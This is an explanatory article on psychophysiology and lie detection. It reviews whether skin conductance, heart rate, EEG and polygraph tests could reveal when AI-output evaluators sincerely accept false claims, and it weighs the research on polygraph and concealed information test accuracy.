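# Can physiological measures show whether people accept false claims?

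## What does it mean to accept a false claim, and what can sensors record?

Psychophysiology studies how bodily signals, such as sweating, heart rate, pupil size and the brain's electrical activity, relate to what people think and feel. *Innovations in Electrodermal Activity Data Collection and Signal Processing* (Posada-Quintero and Chon, 2020) dates research on one of these signals, the skin's electrical conductance, back to 1879. The best-known application of psychophysiology is the polygraph, or lie detector. A less familiar one is testing whether bodily signals can show that a person believes a claim, especially a false one.

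Part of the interest in physiological measures comes from artificial intelligence (AI). Developers use ratings from human evaluators to train, test and approve AI systems. An evaluator who believes a fluent wrong answer will rate it as correct, which raises the question of whether a sensor on the evaluator's finger could detect the mistake.

### Acceptance and false acceptance

To accept a claim is to believe it, or judge it to be true. Confidence is how sure the person is of that judgement. Two evaluators may both accept an answer when one is barely convinced and the other has no doubt. False acceptance is accepting a claim that is false.

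Suppose an AI system says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and an evaluator thinks this is right and approves it. This is a false acceptance because she judges the answer to be correct and the capital is actually Canberra. If the government had moved the capital to Sydney overnight without her knowing, her pulse, sweat glands, brain and judgement would all be the same, but her acceptance would no longer be false. No sensor attached to her could detect that difference. At most, it could record her reaction to something wrong with the answer, such as hesitation caused by a half-memory of Canberra. Experiments would have to show whether people react this way to errors they go on to accept.

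An evaluator can also approve an answer without accepting it. Near the end of a long shift, they may click "approve" without forming a view, or may think the answer is wrong and approve it anyway because a rejection takes longer to write up.

### Three targets for a sensor

Someone who fits an evaluator with sensors could therefore be trying to detect that she is lying about her opinion, that she believes the claim, or that the claim is false. These come apart:

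| AI's answer | Evaluator thinks it is | Evaluator reports it as | Lying about her opinion? | Believes the claim? | Claim false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | right | right | no | yes | yes |
| Sydney | wrong | right | yes | no | yes |
| Canberra | right | right | no | yes | no |
| Canberra | right | wrong | yes | yes | no |

The top row is false acceptance. The evaluator in it is sincere, so even a perfect lie detector would find nothing.

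The evidence is different for lying, belief and falsity. Polygraph research is about lying, where people say something other than what they think. Experiments in which people read statements and rate them true or false are about belief. The useful experiments on falsity itself are those in which readers fail to notice the falsehoods they read. A good result for one does not carry over to another, and it can take some care to tell which one an experiment has measured.

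Romano Cappi, Mirlisenna and colleagues (2026), in *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not*, had 32 volunteers solve sets of logic tasks and rate their own performance. A computer then told them that they were certainly or probably among the best, or among the worst. Whatever it had told them, they had to answer "yes" when a supposed lie-detection expert asked whether they believed they were among the best. Their skin responded more strongly after "certainly among the worst" than after "certainly among the best", with the uncertain cases in between. Two opening questions unrelated to performance produced no significant differences, which is some evidence against the idea that bad news had simply left people agitated.

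The experiment seems to have found a bodily trace of something close to lying, since the researchers varied the conflict between a person's answer and the computer's verdict. But the verdict was random, so the result has no bearing on whether the "yes" was in fact false. The analysis also kept only trials in which participants had just rated themselves among the best, so some of the "liars" may well have believed what they were saying.

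Brouwer, Zander and colleagues (2015) argue in *Using neurophysiological signals that reflect cognitive or affective state* that physiological measures are likely to be useful where other ways of learning about a mental state are missing, unreliable or hard to use. An honest evaluator who accepts an answer will say so if asked, so asking her is an easy alternative to using a sensor to detect acceptance alone. A sensor would be most valuable for detecting whether the answer is false, but that is also the target least connected to anything in her body.

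### Where the signals come from

Most of these signals depend on the autonomic nervous system, the nerves that regulate the internal organs without deliberate control. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for effort or danger, and "arousal" means activation of this branch. The parasympathetic branch slows the heart and supports rest and recovery.

Electrodermal activity (EDA) is change in how well the skin conducts electricity. Posada-Quintero and Chon compare the sweat ducts to variable resistors wired in parallel. As sweat fills more ducts, and fills them higher, the resistance between two electrodes on the skin falls. Only sympathetic nerves drive the sweat glands. The glands on the palms respond more to psychological stimuli than to heat, which makes the hand a good place to measure EDA. The signal has a slow component, the skin conductance level, which according to *Electrodermal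 Activity Analysis at Different Body Locations* shifts over tens of seconds to minutes. Skin conductance responses are brief rises above this level that begin about one to three seconds after a stimulus. Similar rises also occur without any identifiable stimulus.

Heart rate depends on both the sympathetic and parasympathetic branches of the autonomic nervous system. Quigley, Gianaros and colleagues (2024), in *Publication guidelines for human heart rate and heart rate variability studies*, give typical figures for a 40-year-old at rest. Without input from these nerves, the heart's pacemaker would fire every 600 milliseconds, or 100 times a minute. Sympathetic nerves shorten the interval by 35 milliseconds and parasympathetic nerves lengthen it by 280, which gives 845 milliseconds, or 71 beats a minute. A faster heart rate can therefore reflect more sympathetic activity, less parasympathetic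 activity or both. Parasympathetic nerves act in under a second. Sympathetic nerves take longer, but sources differ on how long. *A healthy heart is not a metronome* gives more than five seconds, and *Transient autonomic responses during sustained attention* gives about two and a half.

Heart rate variability (HRV) is variation in the time between heartbeats, much of it linked to breathing. Even a short HRV recording usually lasts around five minutes, so HRV can describe a period of an evaluator's work but hardly her reaction to one sentence. Quigley and colleagues warn that speech disrupts HRV measurement, including the silent mouthing of words during hard mental tasks, and that a single missed beat in a two-minute recording can inflate the estimate several times over.

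An electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes, is the most precise way to time heartbeats. Wearable devices usually rely on photoplethysmography (PPG), which uses light to measure blood volume under the skin. A lamp shines into the skin, and a detector measures how much light comes back or passes through, which varies with each pulse. The pulse wave is harder to time because it lacks a sharp peak, and its shape changes when blood vessels narrow. *A primer on heart rate variability* (Louis and Seligowski, 2026) lists motion, sweat and skin tone as further sources of error.

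Finger temperature depends on the same blood vessels. When sympathetic nerves narrow them, less warm blood reaches the fingertip and the skin cools. *Neurohumoral mechanisms associated with orthostasis*, a review of how the circulation copes with standing up, reports that such reflexes take two to three seconds to begin and five to ten to peak. The skin then needs further time to cool, so temperature is a poor measure of brief reactions.

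The pupil responds more quickly, but primarily to light. *Orienting and Emotional Perception* reports that when a picture appears, the pupil briefly constricts and then widens, more so for pleasant or unpleasant pictures than for neutral ones. When someone reads on a screen, every change in brightness also causes a pupil response.

Electrodes over the eyebrow and cheek record electrical activity in the muscles used to frown and smile. This activity can change within a fraction of a second. Romano Cappi and colleagues measured it in both muscles and found no reliable difference between deception and truth in either.

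Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Each electrode picks up the summed voltage of many nerve cells, with a resolution of milliseconds. Researchers look for patterns such as the P300, a wave that appears roughly 300 milliseconds after an event that matters to the person and has their attention. They usually average over many repetitions to see such small waves, though Brouwer and colleagues report that a computer can sometimes distinguish attended from unattended stimuli from a single presentation. The electrodes also pick up eye movements and muscle tension.

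### Scoring one skin conductance response

Researchers need a rule to decide what counts as a "response" in a continuous conductance signal. Romano Cappi and colleagues took the 11 seconds of signal that began when the supposed expert started her question, filtered out slow drift and rapid noise, and used the first second as a baseline. Their program then searched for a low point one to three seconds after the baseline ended, which marks the onset of the response, and for a peak one to three seconds after the low point. The size of the response is the difference between the low point and the peak, measured in microsiemens (µS), the unit of conductance. They discarded anything smaller than 0.01 µS.

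In an invented trial, the trace reaches a low point of 0.04 µS at 1.8 seconds after the stimulus and a peak of 0.19 µS at 3.9 seconds. The response starts inside the onset window, peaks 2.1 seconds later, and measures 0.15 µS. A rise that began at half a second would not count, because the glands could hardly have reacted to the stimulus so soon. A rise of 0.006 µS would be too small to count, even at the right time.

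Other laboratories use different criteria. Posada-Quintero and Chon give one to five seconds for the onset, half a second to five seconds for the rise, and a usual minimum size of 0.04 or 0.05 µS. A well-timed rise of 0.03 µS is therefore noise by their criteria, though it counts as a response under the other rule. The procedure also needs a known moment when the stimulus begins, which a spoken question provides. When an evaluator reads three paragraphs of AI output, nobody knows when they reach the sentence containing the error unless something like an eye tracker records it.

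Many trials produce no scorable skin response. Romano Cappi and colleagues had scorable responses from only 21 of the 27 people who gave confidence ratings in the deception condition, 28 of 32 in the uncertainty condition and 29 of 31 in the truth condition. Judging by the degrees of freedom in their statistical models, they scored about 261 responses from 379 rated trials, a loss of roughly three in ten. The loss was much higher in *Stimulation of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, an experiment on fear responses that also used a minimum of 0.01 µS, where 63.8 per cent of trials on the first day and 69.5 per cent on the second showed no response.

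Some people's skin conductance barely responds. Lonsdorf, Klingelhöfer-Jens and colleagues (2019), in *Navigating the garden of forking paths for data exclusions*, reviewed experiments in which participants learn that a signal predicts something unpleasant. Studies that excluded "non-responders" removed between 0 and 14 per cent of their participants for this reason, and the smallest change they counted as a response ranged from 0.01 to 0.05 µS. Data can also be lost for other reasons. *The effect of being watched on facial EMG and autonomic activity* reports losing the skin data of 10 out of 44 people to technical problems, and excluding 14.8 per cent of the remaining trials because the signal had risen too early.

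Laboratories handle trials with no skin response in different ways. Romano Cappi and colleagues left them out, so they compared only the sizes of actual responses. The fear experiment and the study of being watched counted them as zeros, so their results combine how often people responded with how strongly. No statistical convention would help an evaluator much, because a flat trace beside a wrong answer could come from calm acceptance or from a person whose skin rarely reacts to anything.

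### One response, many causes

A rise in a physiological trace can have many causes. Danyluck, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Understanding of the Psychological Meaning of Physiological Synchrony*, point out that heart rate can go up with threat, joy, mental effort or the regulation of body temperature, and that the brow muscle tightens in anger, sadness, anxiety and concentration. Heat, emotion, fine movement and attention can all produce the same rise in skin conductance, though they reach the sweat glands by partly different routes through the brain.

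*Orienting and Emotional Perception* reports that even neutral pictures modestly increase skin conductance if they are new. An evaluator might therefore respond as strongly to a surprising truth as to a surprising falsehood. Room temperature also affects skin conductance. *Wearable Sensing for Personal Thermal Comfort in the Built Environment* notes that sweating in response to heat often starts before people notice any discomfort, so asking evaluators whether the room feels warm would not rule out heat as the cause.

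One emotion can also have opposite effects on the same organ. Fear generally speeds up the heart, but frightening pictures usually slow it. *Autonomic nervous system reactions to secondary exposure to disaster-related imagery* reports that videos of earthquakes and tsunamis lowered heart rate compared with neutral videos, and attributes this to closer attention to the screen. Someone reading AI output is in much the same position as these viewers, with nothing to run from.

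Ordinary working conditions can also confound these measures. Brouwer and colleagues explain that an apparent EEG difference between hard and easy tasks may come from people frowning more at the hard ones. They also describe an experiment in which task difficulty changed every two minutes. Averaged over the group, heart rate rose very reliably with difficulty. But it was a poor guide to the level a person was working at, because everyone's heart slowed during the session, so a high reading could result from a hard task or from one early in the session. A reliable average difference between two conditions may therefore be of little use for judging one person at one moment, as an alarm for evaluators would have to do.

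The difficulty would disappear if a response accompanied one mental state, and only that state, in all people and situations. Danyluck and colleagues call such a relation an invariant and say that nobody has clearly established one. Quigley and colleagues write that heart rate and its variability have "no one-to-one mapping onto any psychological state". Researchers can more realistically hope to find what Danyluck and colleagues call a marker, a pattern that identifies one state within a restricted set of circumstances. This generally requires combining several measures and tightly controlling the situation.

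Even a good marker of acceptance would not show that the accepted claim is false, because people also accept many true claims. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* describes a chain of inferences that runs from an observation to a mental state, and sometimes on to a further matter such as whether a statement is true. Each inference relies on patterns learned from earlier cases. To detect false acceptance, someone would have to infer belief from the signal, then falsity from the belief.

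Sensor readings of false acceptance are easier to check than readings of stress or fatigue. Researchers can plant claims they know to be false, ask people whether they accept them, and compare the sensor's output with both the planted errors and the answers. With stress or fatigue, the correct reading is often unclear because self-report and behaviour are both imperfect guides.

### Measuring accuracy

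Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, which here means the share of wrongly accepted answers that set off the alarm. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the test leaves unflagged. The base rate is how common the condition is among those tested, and it helps determine how many of the flags are correct. The majority baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common outcome. If evaluators wrongly accept 10 of every 100 answers they judge, a program that never raises an alarm is right 90 times out of 100, with perfect specificity and a sensitivity of zero. A sensor with an accuracy of 88 per cent on the same answers would be less accurate than that program.

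## What does a polygraph test measure, and how accurate is it?

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance while someone answers questions. Examiners infer lying from these measurements rather than detecting it directly. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by the National Research Council, explains their claim that the body reacts more strongly when a person lies than when the same person tells the truth. A committee of experts from the Council, an American scientific body, reviewed the research to assess that claim.

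A strong reaction means little on its own, because some people's bodies react strongly to almost everything. Examiners therefore compare one person's reactions to different questions. *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* describes two tests that do this. The comparison question test, the most common polygraph test worldwide, is meant to show whether someone is lying. The concealed information test is meant to show whether they remember a particular detail of a crime.

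### The comparison question test

Suppose cash has gone missing from an office safe and the police want to test an employee. The examiner begins with an interview to explain the procedure, go through the questions so that the employee understands them, and try to convince the employee that the machine will catch any lie. The examiner may ask the employee to lie about something trivial and then show that the machine detected it. The National Research Council notes that these demonstrations sometimes involve deceiving the employee.

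The relevant questions are about the theft itself, such as "Did you take the money from the safe?" The comparison questions are deliberately broad and are about other misdeeds, such as "Have you ever stolen a small object from your place of work?" Few people can deny this with complete confidence, but the examiner chooses and presents the question so that the employee will probably say no. In the "directed lie" version, the examiner instead tells the employee to answer falsely. *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) defends the test and describes a typical version with three questions of each kind.

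The employee then answers "yes" or "no" to each question with the sensors attached, and the examiner usually asks the full list of questions several times. A person or a computer scores the recording. In the "seven-position" method, the scorer compares each relevant question with a nearby comparison question, one signal at a time, and gives the pair a number from −3 to +3, which is negative if the relevant question produced the bigger reaction.

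In a made-up example, the employee's skin conductance rises by 0.30 µS after the question about the safe and by 0.15 µS after the question about small objects, and the scorer gives this pair of questions a score of −1. The scorer then adds up the scores for all the questions, signals and repetitions. If the cut-offs are −6 and +6, a total of −8 counts as deceptive, +7 as truthful, and −4 as inconclusive.

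If the employee reacted strongly to the question about the safe, the examiner will then typically say so, ask for an explanation, and perhaps record again. The National Research Council therefore says the result comes from both an interrogation and a measurement, and that it is misleading to call the examination purely physiological.

The choice of cut-offs also affects who gets accused. Honts and colleagues describe testimony from a 2016 criminal case about how the FBI, the US federal police agency, used polygraphs. The FBI put great weight on catching liars and almost none on avoiding false accusations, and it treated inconclusive results as signs of deception. Honts had earlier estimated that only 17 per cent of innocent people tested under this policy would avoid interrogation.

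### Why an innocent person may fail

An older form of polygraph test compared people's reactions to relevant questions with their reactions to irrelevant ones, such as "Is today Monday?" But almost anyone, guilty or innocent, would react more to an accusation of robbery than to a question about the day of the week. Comparison questions are meant to fix this by giving innocent people a different question to worry about.

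The test assumes that guilty and innocent people worry about different questions. A guilty employee may be lying about both the safe and the small objects, but the lie about the safe could have far worse consequences for them, so they should react more to that question. An innocent employee should react more to the question about small objects, because they can answer the question about the safe truthfully but are lying or at least unsure about the small objects.

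Critics doubt the assumption about innocent people, who can see which of the two questions might lead to an arrest. The National Research Council gives the example of an innocent weapons scientist, who might react more when asked whether they have committed espionage than when asked whether they have ever taken something that wasn't theirs. The same could happen to someone who has been falsely accused before, or who thinks the examiner already suspects them. The council's committee also found that no mock-crime study had independently verified that liars find the relevant questions more stimulating, or that truthful people do not.

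In *Effective Policing*, Iacono calls the comparison question test "biased against the innocent". Figures from Honts and colleagues give this some support. In 11 studies from the middle of the range of accuracy, they found inconclusive results for 18.3 per cent of innocent people and 10 per cent of guilty people. Guilty people also received correct results more often than innocent people. The imbalance is noticeable, but it falls far short of showing that most innocent people fail.

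It is also unclear why lying should cause a reaction. The National Research Council discusses several theories, including that the habit of answering honestly conflicts with the motive to lie, that people learn as they grow up to associate lying with unpleasant emotions, and that liars fear the consequences of getting caught. But a false accusation could also produce conflict, bring back unpleasant memories or make someone afraid of the consequences. The conflict theory has the further problem that people react to questions even when they do not answer them.

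### The concealed information test

The concealed information test uses multiple-choice questions instead of accusations. The questions must be about details of the crime that only the investigators and someone with direct knowledge of it would know. In the National Research Council's example from a burglary investigation, the examiner asks where the burglar got in and offers five options: the front entrance, the kitchen door, the bathroom window, the balcony, or a room on the second floor.

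Suppose the burglar climbed in over the balcony. A suspect who knows this should react more to "balcony" than to the other four options. A suspect who knows nothing about the burglary has no reason to react more to any one option, so there is a one in five chance that their strongest reaction will be to "balcony".

A reaction to one question is therefore weak evidence, but an examiner can ask several. With six questions of five options each, the chance that an innocent suspect reacts most to the correct detail every time is (1/5)⁶, or 1 in 15,625. The National Research Council does the same calculation for five questions and gets 1 in 3,125.

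A rule that requires six hits out of six would rarely fail innocent people but would miss many guilty ones. A guilty suspect who had a 70 per cent chance of reacting most to the correct detail on each question would get all six hits only about 12 per cent of the time. If the examiner required only four hits, this suspect would fail the test about 74 per cent of the time, and an innocent suspect would fail about 1.7 per cent of the time.

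These calculations hold only if the questions are independent and no option stands out to an innocent person. If a newspaper has mentioned the balcony, or if a balcony is the obvious way into that building, the chance is no longer one in five. The National Research Council also notes that someone who owns an unregistered pistol may react strongly to questions about handguns even if they know nothing about the gun used in a murder.

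The test also cannot tell a burglar from a witness who saw the burglar on the balcony, because it detects whether a person knows a detail or thinks they know it. The National Research Council notes that the method can be used even if the information is incorrect, so a strong reaction would not prove that the burglar had used the balcony.

### Reacting to what matters

The usual explanation for the concealed information test is the orienting response, the body's reaction to something new or significant. The physiologist Ivan Pavlov noticed that his dogs' trained reactions failed when something unexpected happened, because the dogs turned to investigate it. People do something similar when they hear their own name across a noisy room. On this account, the word "balcony" causes a somewhat similar reaction in a burglar who broke in through one.

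The physical responses fit this explanation. *Deception research today* reports that people who know about a crime respond to its details with larger changes in skin conductance, suppressed breathing and a slower heart rate. If fear of getting caught were the main cause, one might expect the heart to speed up.

An experiment with playing cards gives better evidence that significance matters more than lying. The National Research Council describes a test in which a person picks a card and an examiner then asks about it and several others. The person either denies special knowledge of every card, which is a lie only about the chosen one, or claims special knowledge of every card, which is a lie about all the others. In both versions, the chosen card produces a different reaction from the rest, even when it is the only card the person is telling the truth about.

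The card experiment suggests that a physical reaction can show that something is important to a person without showing whether it is true, false, or a lie. This matters if the aim is to learn what someone thinks of a claim. Still, saying something false may add to the reaction. Ben-Shakhar and Elaad's *The validity of psychophysiological detection of information with the Guilty Knowledge Test* (2003), a meta-analysis of this kind of test under its older name, found that the test worked better when people had to answer "no" aloud.

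The signals do not all seem to reflect the same process, which fits the fact that different nerves control sweating and the slowing of the heart. A common account is that the skin response occurs when a person recognises a detail, while the slower heart rate and suppressed breathing come partly from the effort of hiding a reaction. If so, someone who recognised a detail but did not want to hide it might show little besides the skin response.

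*P300 amplitudes in the concealed information test* (Gamer and Berti, 2012) compared skin conductance with brain activity. Twenty people carried out a mock crime and took the test a week later. Their skin conductance responded more to central details of the crime than to peripheral ones. The P300, a brain wave measured by EEG, depended less on how deeply they had processed the details. A guilty person who had barely noticed a detail might therefore show recognition of it in the EEG but not in skin conductance.

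Different signals can also give different results within one small experiment. In *The effect of age-related decline in physiological activity*, published in January 2026, heart rate differed depending on whether people were hiding knowledge or did not have it. Breathing did not differ reliably among the 28 people in that comparison. Skin conductance differed, but the researchers could use data from only 19 people because the other nine had shown no skin response in at least one condition.

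### What the National Research Council found

The National Research Council committee found 194 studies of polygraph accuracy but could use only 57 of them. Among other requirements, a study had to include both guilty and innocent people, establish the truth independently, and have the charts scored by someone who did not know who was guilty. Even the studies that qualified were mostly weak. On a five-point scale where 1 is best, only 18 per cent scored 2 or better for ruling out other explanations for their results, and only 9 per cent for relevance to real polygraph testing.

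A National Research Council committee measured polygraph accuracy with an index that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect test. The index can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen liar's chart looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person's. In 52 sets of laboratory data, covering 3,099 examinations, the median index was 0.86, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.81 and 0.91. Seven sets of data from real investigations, covering 582 tests, had a median of 0.89, which was statistically indistinguishable from the laboratory median.

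An index of 0.86 corresponds to about 78 per cent correct results in each group, not 86 per cent, if the scores of liars and truthful people follow bell curves of equal width and the cut-off has the same error rate for both groups. A stricter cut-off that wrongly flagged only 10 per cent of truthful people would catch about 60 per cent of liars.

Individual studies varied widely around such averages. The National Research Council found that sensitivity ranged from 43 to 100 per cent at cut-offs that flagged roughly 10 per cent of truthful people. Small samples explain some of this variation, since the median laboratory study had only 48 people, but the differences were too large to be due to chance alone. The committee found little else to explain them. Accuracy was not related to a study's size, quality or funding source, and newer studies were, if anything, slightly less accurate than older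 ones.

The committee also thought all these figures were probably too high for ordinary polygraph testing. Medical tests usually perform worse in general use than in their first trials, where researchers follow the procedure carefully and test people whose condition is clear. Laboratory studies of the polygraph have the same advantages, and they tend to test people straight after the mock crime, before they can forget it or calm down. In real investigations, the examiner usually knows something about the case, and their expectations may influence how they run the test.

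The National Research Council concluded that polygraph tests about specific incidents can distinguish lying from truth-telling at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection" in people untrained in countermeasures, which are physical or mental tricks used to change the result. The committee did not think it justified to extend these results to employee screening, where the questions are general and very few people are guilty. It judged the polygraph too inaccurate for finding a few spies among thousands of loyal staff.

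According to the same report, a polygraph may be useful even where it is not accurate. Someone who believes the machine will expose them may confess, or may never apply for a sensitive job. But people can believe in a polygraph whether or not it is accurate, so the number of confessions does not measure its accuracy.

### The dispute since 2003

In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), Iacono and Ben-Shakhar reviewed research from the 15 years after the National Research Council's report on the polygraph. They concluded that the quality of the research had changed little and that the report's conclusions still stood, including that the comparison question test's error rate is unknown. They also accused the test's supporters of misrepresenting the council's analysis as evidence that the test is at least 90 per cent accurate.

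Honts and colleagues reply with much more data. They collected 138 sets of results, 43 per cent of which appeared too late for the 2003 review, and deliberately included studies that earlier reviewers had rejected as substandard. They say earlier reviews, including one by the American Polygraph Association in 2011, generally put accuracy above 85 per cent.

The main measure of accuracy was the correlation between a person's guilt and the test's result, with inconclusive results counted as halfway between right and wrong. The correlation was 0.69, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the 11 studies from the middle of the range, 86 per cent of decisions were correct.

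The 86 per cent figure excludes inconclusive results. If the 11 studies had tested equal numbers of guilty and innocent people, about 14 in every 100 tests would have ended without a decision and about 74 with a correct one. Excluding inconclusive results is reasonable if an examiner can test again, but less so if everyone tested needs an answer, or if an agency treats "inconclusive" as "deceptive".

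Honts and colleagues also point out that people without instruments detect lies with only about 54 per cent accuracy. They think it is indefensible to make the police rely on near-chance judgements just because the polygraph is imperfect. They compare the polygraph to aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades without fully understanding how it works. The comparison is a fair answer to the complaint that the test lacks a theory, but not to the complaint that nobody knows its error rate. Answering that complaint depends on whether the studies are sound.

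Honts and colleagues found that polygraph accuracy rose with motivation. Accuracy, expressed as a correlation, was 0.61 in studies where nothing depended on the result, 0.65 where people could win or lose something, and 0.76 where there were real consequences. Critics have long argued that laboratory studies are a poor guide to real cases because a student in a mock crime has nothing to fear. If Honts and colleagues are right, these studies underestimate the polygraph's accuracy.

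However, the studies with real consequences were essentially the studies of real investigations, so the effect of motivation cannot be separated from the other differences between real cases and experiments. When the same researchers looked at experiments alone, the difference between no motivation and some motivation was small and not statistically significant. The apparent benefit of high stakes therefore comes largely from field studies, whose results the critics trust least.

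### Cases confirmed by confession

To measure the polygraph's accuracy in real investigations, researchers need to know who was guilty. They usually rely on confessions from the person tested or from someone else involved in the case. But people often confess because they have failed the polygraph, so the test result affects which cases end up in the study.

The National Research Council gives an example of this problem. Suppose 300 guilty suspects take a polygraph test and it correctly flags 200 of them, a sensitivity of 67 per cent. The police press harder on the suspects who failed, and 30 per cent of them confess, compared with 10 per cent of those who passed.

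| Guilty suspects | Number | Confess | Enter the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the polygraph | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| Passed the polygraph | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Total | 300 | | 70 |

The researchers see only the 70 suspects who confessed, of whom 60 failed the test, so they conclude that the test's sensitivity is 86 per cent. If the true sensitivity were 80 per cent, the same procedure would give 92 per cent. Having an independent expert rescore the charts would not solve this, because the suspects who did not confess would still be left out.

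The bias can be stronger than this. If the police question only those who fail, and nobody who passes confesses, every guilty suspect in the study will have failed the test. The study would report a sensitivity of 100 per cent even if the examiner decided the results by tossing a coin. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar have used a similar thought experiment to argue that a test no better than chance could look highly accurate in a field study.

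Honts and colleagues call the thought experiment an invention built on untenable assumptions. They report that none of 42 peer-reviewed field studies had as many false accusations as correct ones, and they find it implausible that all of these results are artefacts. They also cite two studies that used an algorithm on paired tests, instead of confessions, to work out who was guilty. These studies found correlations of 0.72 and 0.80, compared with an average of 0.71 across field studies.

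The two studies are the more persuasive part of this reply, although there are only two and critics dispute the method. The number of other field studies matters less, since 42 studies with the same bias would all err in the same direction. Honts and colleagues themselves describe the methods of the field studies as "surprisingly and disturbingly invariant" and say that almost all determine guilt from confessions. The laboratory results make it unlikely that the comparison question test performs only at chance in real cases, but these problems mean that the field results cannot establish how much better than chance it is.

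Financial and professional interests also make the evidence on accuracy harder to judge. According to the National Research Council, agencies that rely on the polygraph have funded most polygraph research. The 2021 meta-analysis has three authors, two of whom are licensed examiners who also testify as experts, and one of them edits a polygraph journal. They disclose this and point out that researchers on both sides of the dispute appear in court.

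Courts also disagree about whether to admit polygraph results. Honts and colleagues report that New Mexico has admitted them since 1975 without requiring both sides to consent, that about half of US states admit them if both sides agree, and that Belgium allowed them in criminal cases in 2020. A 1988 US law sharply limited employers' use of polygraphs.

### How accurate is the concealed information test?

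The concealed information test has a better scientific reputation. *Effects of Mood on Psychophysiological Detection of Concealed Information* reports that researchers generally agree that it rests on solid principles and uses proper control questions. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* describes an early mock-crime experiment in which the psychologist David Lykken, using only skin conductance, identified 88 per cent of the guilty participants and wrongly flagged none of the innocent ones. In a second experiment, based on biographical details, he correctly identified all 20 people.

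Later estimates of average accuracy are lower. The National Research Council found a median accuracy index of 0.88 across 13 data sets for the concealed information test and 0.85 across 37 data sets for the comparison question test. The difference was not statistically significant, and the committee called the evidence that one test is more accurate "suggestive but far from conclusive".

Meta-analyses usually report the difference between the average scores of guilty and innocent people in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. *Effects of Mood on Psychophysiological Detection of Concealed Information* reports that Ben-Shakhar and Elaad found an overall difference of 1.55 for skin conductance. The difference was larger in mock-crime studies than in other kinds, and largest in ten studies whose conditions were closest to ideal for the test. Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner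 combined experiments that used the P300 instead of skin conductance. The table converts these differences into the accuracy index, again assuming bell curves of equal width.

| Evidence | Signal | Difference (standard deviations) | Approximate accuracy index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Shakhar and Elaad, all studies | Skin conductance | 1.55 | 0.86 |
| Ben-Shakhar and Elaad, mock crimes | Skin conductance | 2.09 | 0.93 |
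| Ben-Shakhar and Elaad, ten studies near ideal conditions | Skin conductance | 3.12 | 0.99 |
| Knappe and colleagues | P300 | 1.70 | 0.89 |
| Honts and colleagues, comparison question test | Several combined | 1.92 | 0.91 |

The bottom row combines several bodily signals and includes the field studies that rely on confessions, while each figure above it is based on one signal. It therefore does not show that the comparison question test is more accurate than the average concealed information test.

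*Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test* reports, citing Ben-Shakhar and Elaad, that the test catches 83 per cent of people with concealed knowledge and wrongly flags 4 per cent of the others. On the same bell-curve assumption, these figures would require a difference of about 2.7 standard deviations. They therefore probably describe the test under good conditions, which include people who are motivated to beat the test and at least five questions, rather than the average study.

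Almost all of this evidence comes from laboratories, where the researcher decides what the "criminal" sees and can make sure they notice it. A real burglar may have forgotten the colour of the curtains or never looked at them. Honts and colleagues argue that nobody has established the test's accuracy in the field, and that it missed many guilty people in the field data that exist. They favour the rival test, but the theory gives some reason to believe them, since a person cannot recognise a detail they never noticed.

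Police also need several suitable details that they have kept secret, and they often lack them. According to Honts and colleagues, Japan is the only country whose police use the test widely. Its 80 to 100 examiners carry out about 5,000 tests a year, which would amount to roughly 0.6 per cent of the crimes investigated there in 2018.

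## What does a polygraph show when someone sincerely believes a falsehood?

People can say false things without lying. In *True lies*, Langleben, Dattilio and Guthei (2006) define a lie as a deliberate attempt to convince someone of a claim the speaker believes is false. It doesn't matter whether the claim is actually false, so an evaluator who sincerely approves "Sydney" as the capital of Australia is being honest.

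### The sincere-mistake argument

According to the usual theories of the polygraph, liars react because of something that comes with knowing they are lying, such as fear of getting caught. Someone who sincerely believes a falsehood isn't lying when she states it, so her body should react as it would if the claim were true. She could still fail the test, as innocent people sometimes do, but she should be no more likely to fail than someone who is honest and correct.

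Langleben and colleagues describe a legal case in which a woman accused her former psychiatrist of sexually abusing her during treatment. The psychiatrist denied it. The lawyers on both sides asked for polygraph tests, and both women passed. The dispute was about physical acts, so one account had to be false. Langleben and colleagues think the patient probably had a delusion, in which case both women said what they believed.

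But nobody established what had happened, and ordinary polygraph errors could produce the same result. Suppose the test correctly classifies 78 per cent of liars and 78 per cent of truthful people. If one of the two women was lying, both would pass about 17 per cent of the time (0.22 × 0.78). If both were sincere, both would pass about 61 per cent of the time (0.78 × 0.78). The 61 per cent figure assumes that a deluded person passes as often as a truthful one, which is what the case is supposed to show.

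A better instrument would not remove the problem. Langleben and colleagues have higher hopes for functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow in the brain, because lying takes place in the brain rather than the sweat glands. But they expect that a scan would also classify an answer by whether it matches what the person believes, regardless of whether it is true.

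The argument could still fail in practice. People often half-believe things, so a "yes" from someone with doubts might look partly like a lie. Experiments on uncertainty test for this. The body might also react to some trace of the truth that the person cannot consciously recall, which experiments on false memories test for.

### When people are unsure

Romano Cappi and colleagues required volunteers to claim that they were among the best even when the computer's verdict was uncertain. A participant who had just read "You are probably among the worst" could not know whether her "yes" was a lie. The researchers expected people to react in these trials as they did when telling the truth, because they thought people would sincerely overrate themselves.

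Skin responses were about 16 per cent larger under uncertainty than under truth, and about 44 per cent larger under deception, after conversion from the statistical model's logarithmic scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants also rated how convincing they had been. Their ratings were 4.5 points lower under uncertainty than under truth, and 10.5 points lower under deception.

Romano Cappi and colleagues also report a partial eta squared of 0.197 for skin conductance, which would normally mean that the conditions explained about a fifth of the variation not explained by other factors. However, the usual formula gives only about 0.05 when applied to their test statistic and its 258 degrees of freedom. The published figure seems to have been calculated with people, rather than individual responses, as the unit of analysis, but with either figure, most of the variation had other causes.

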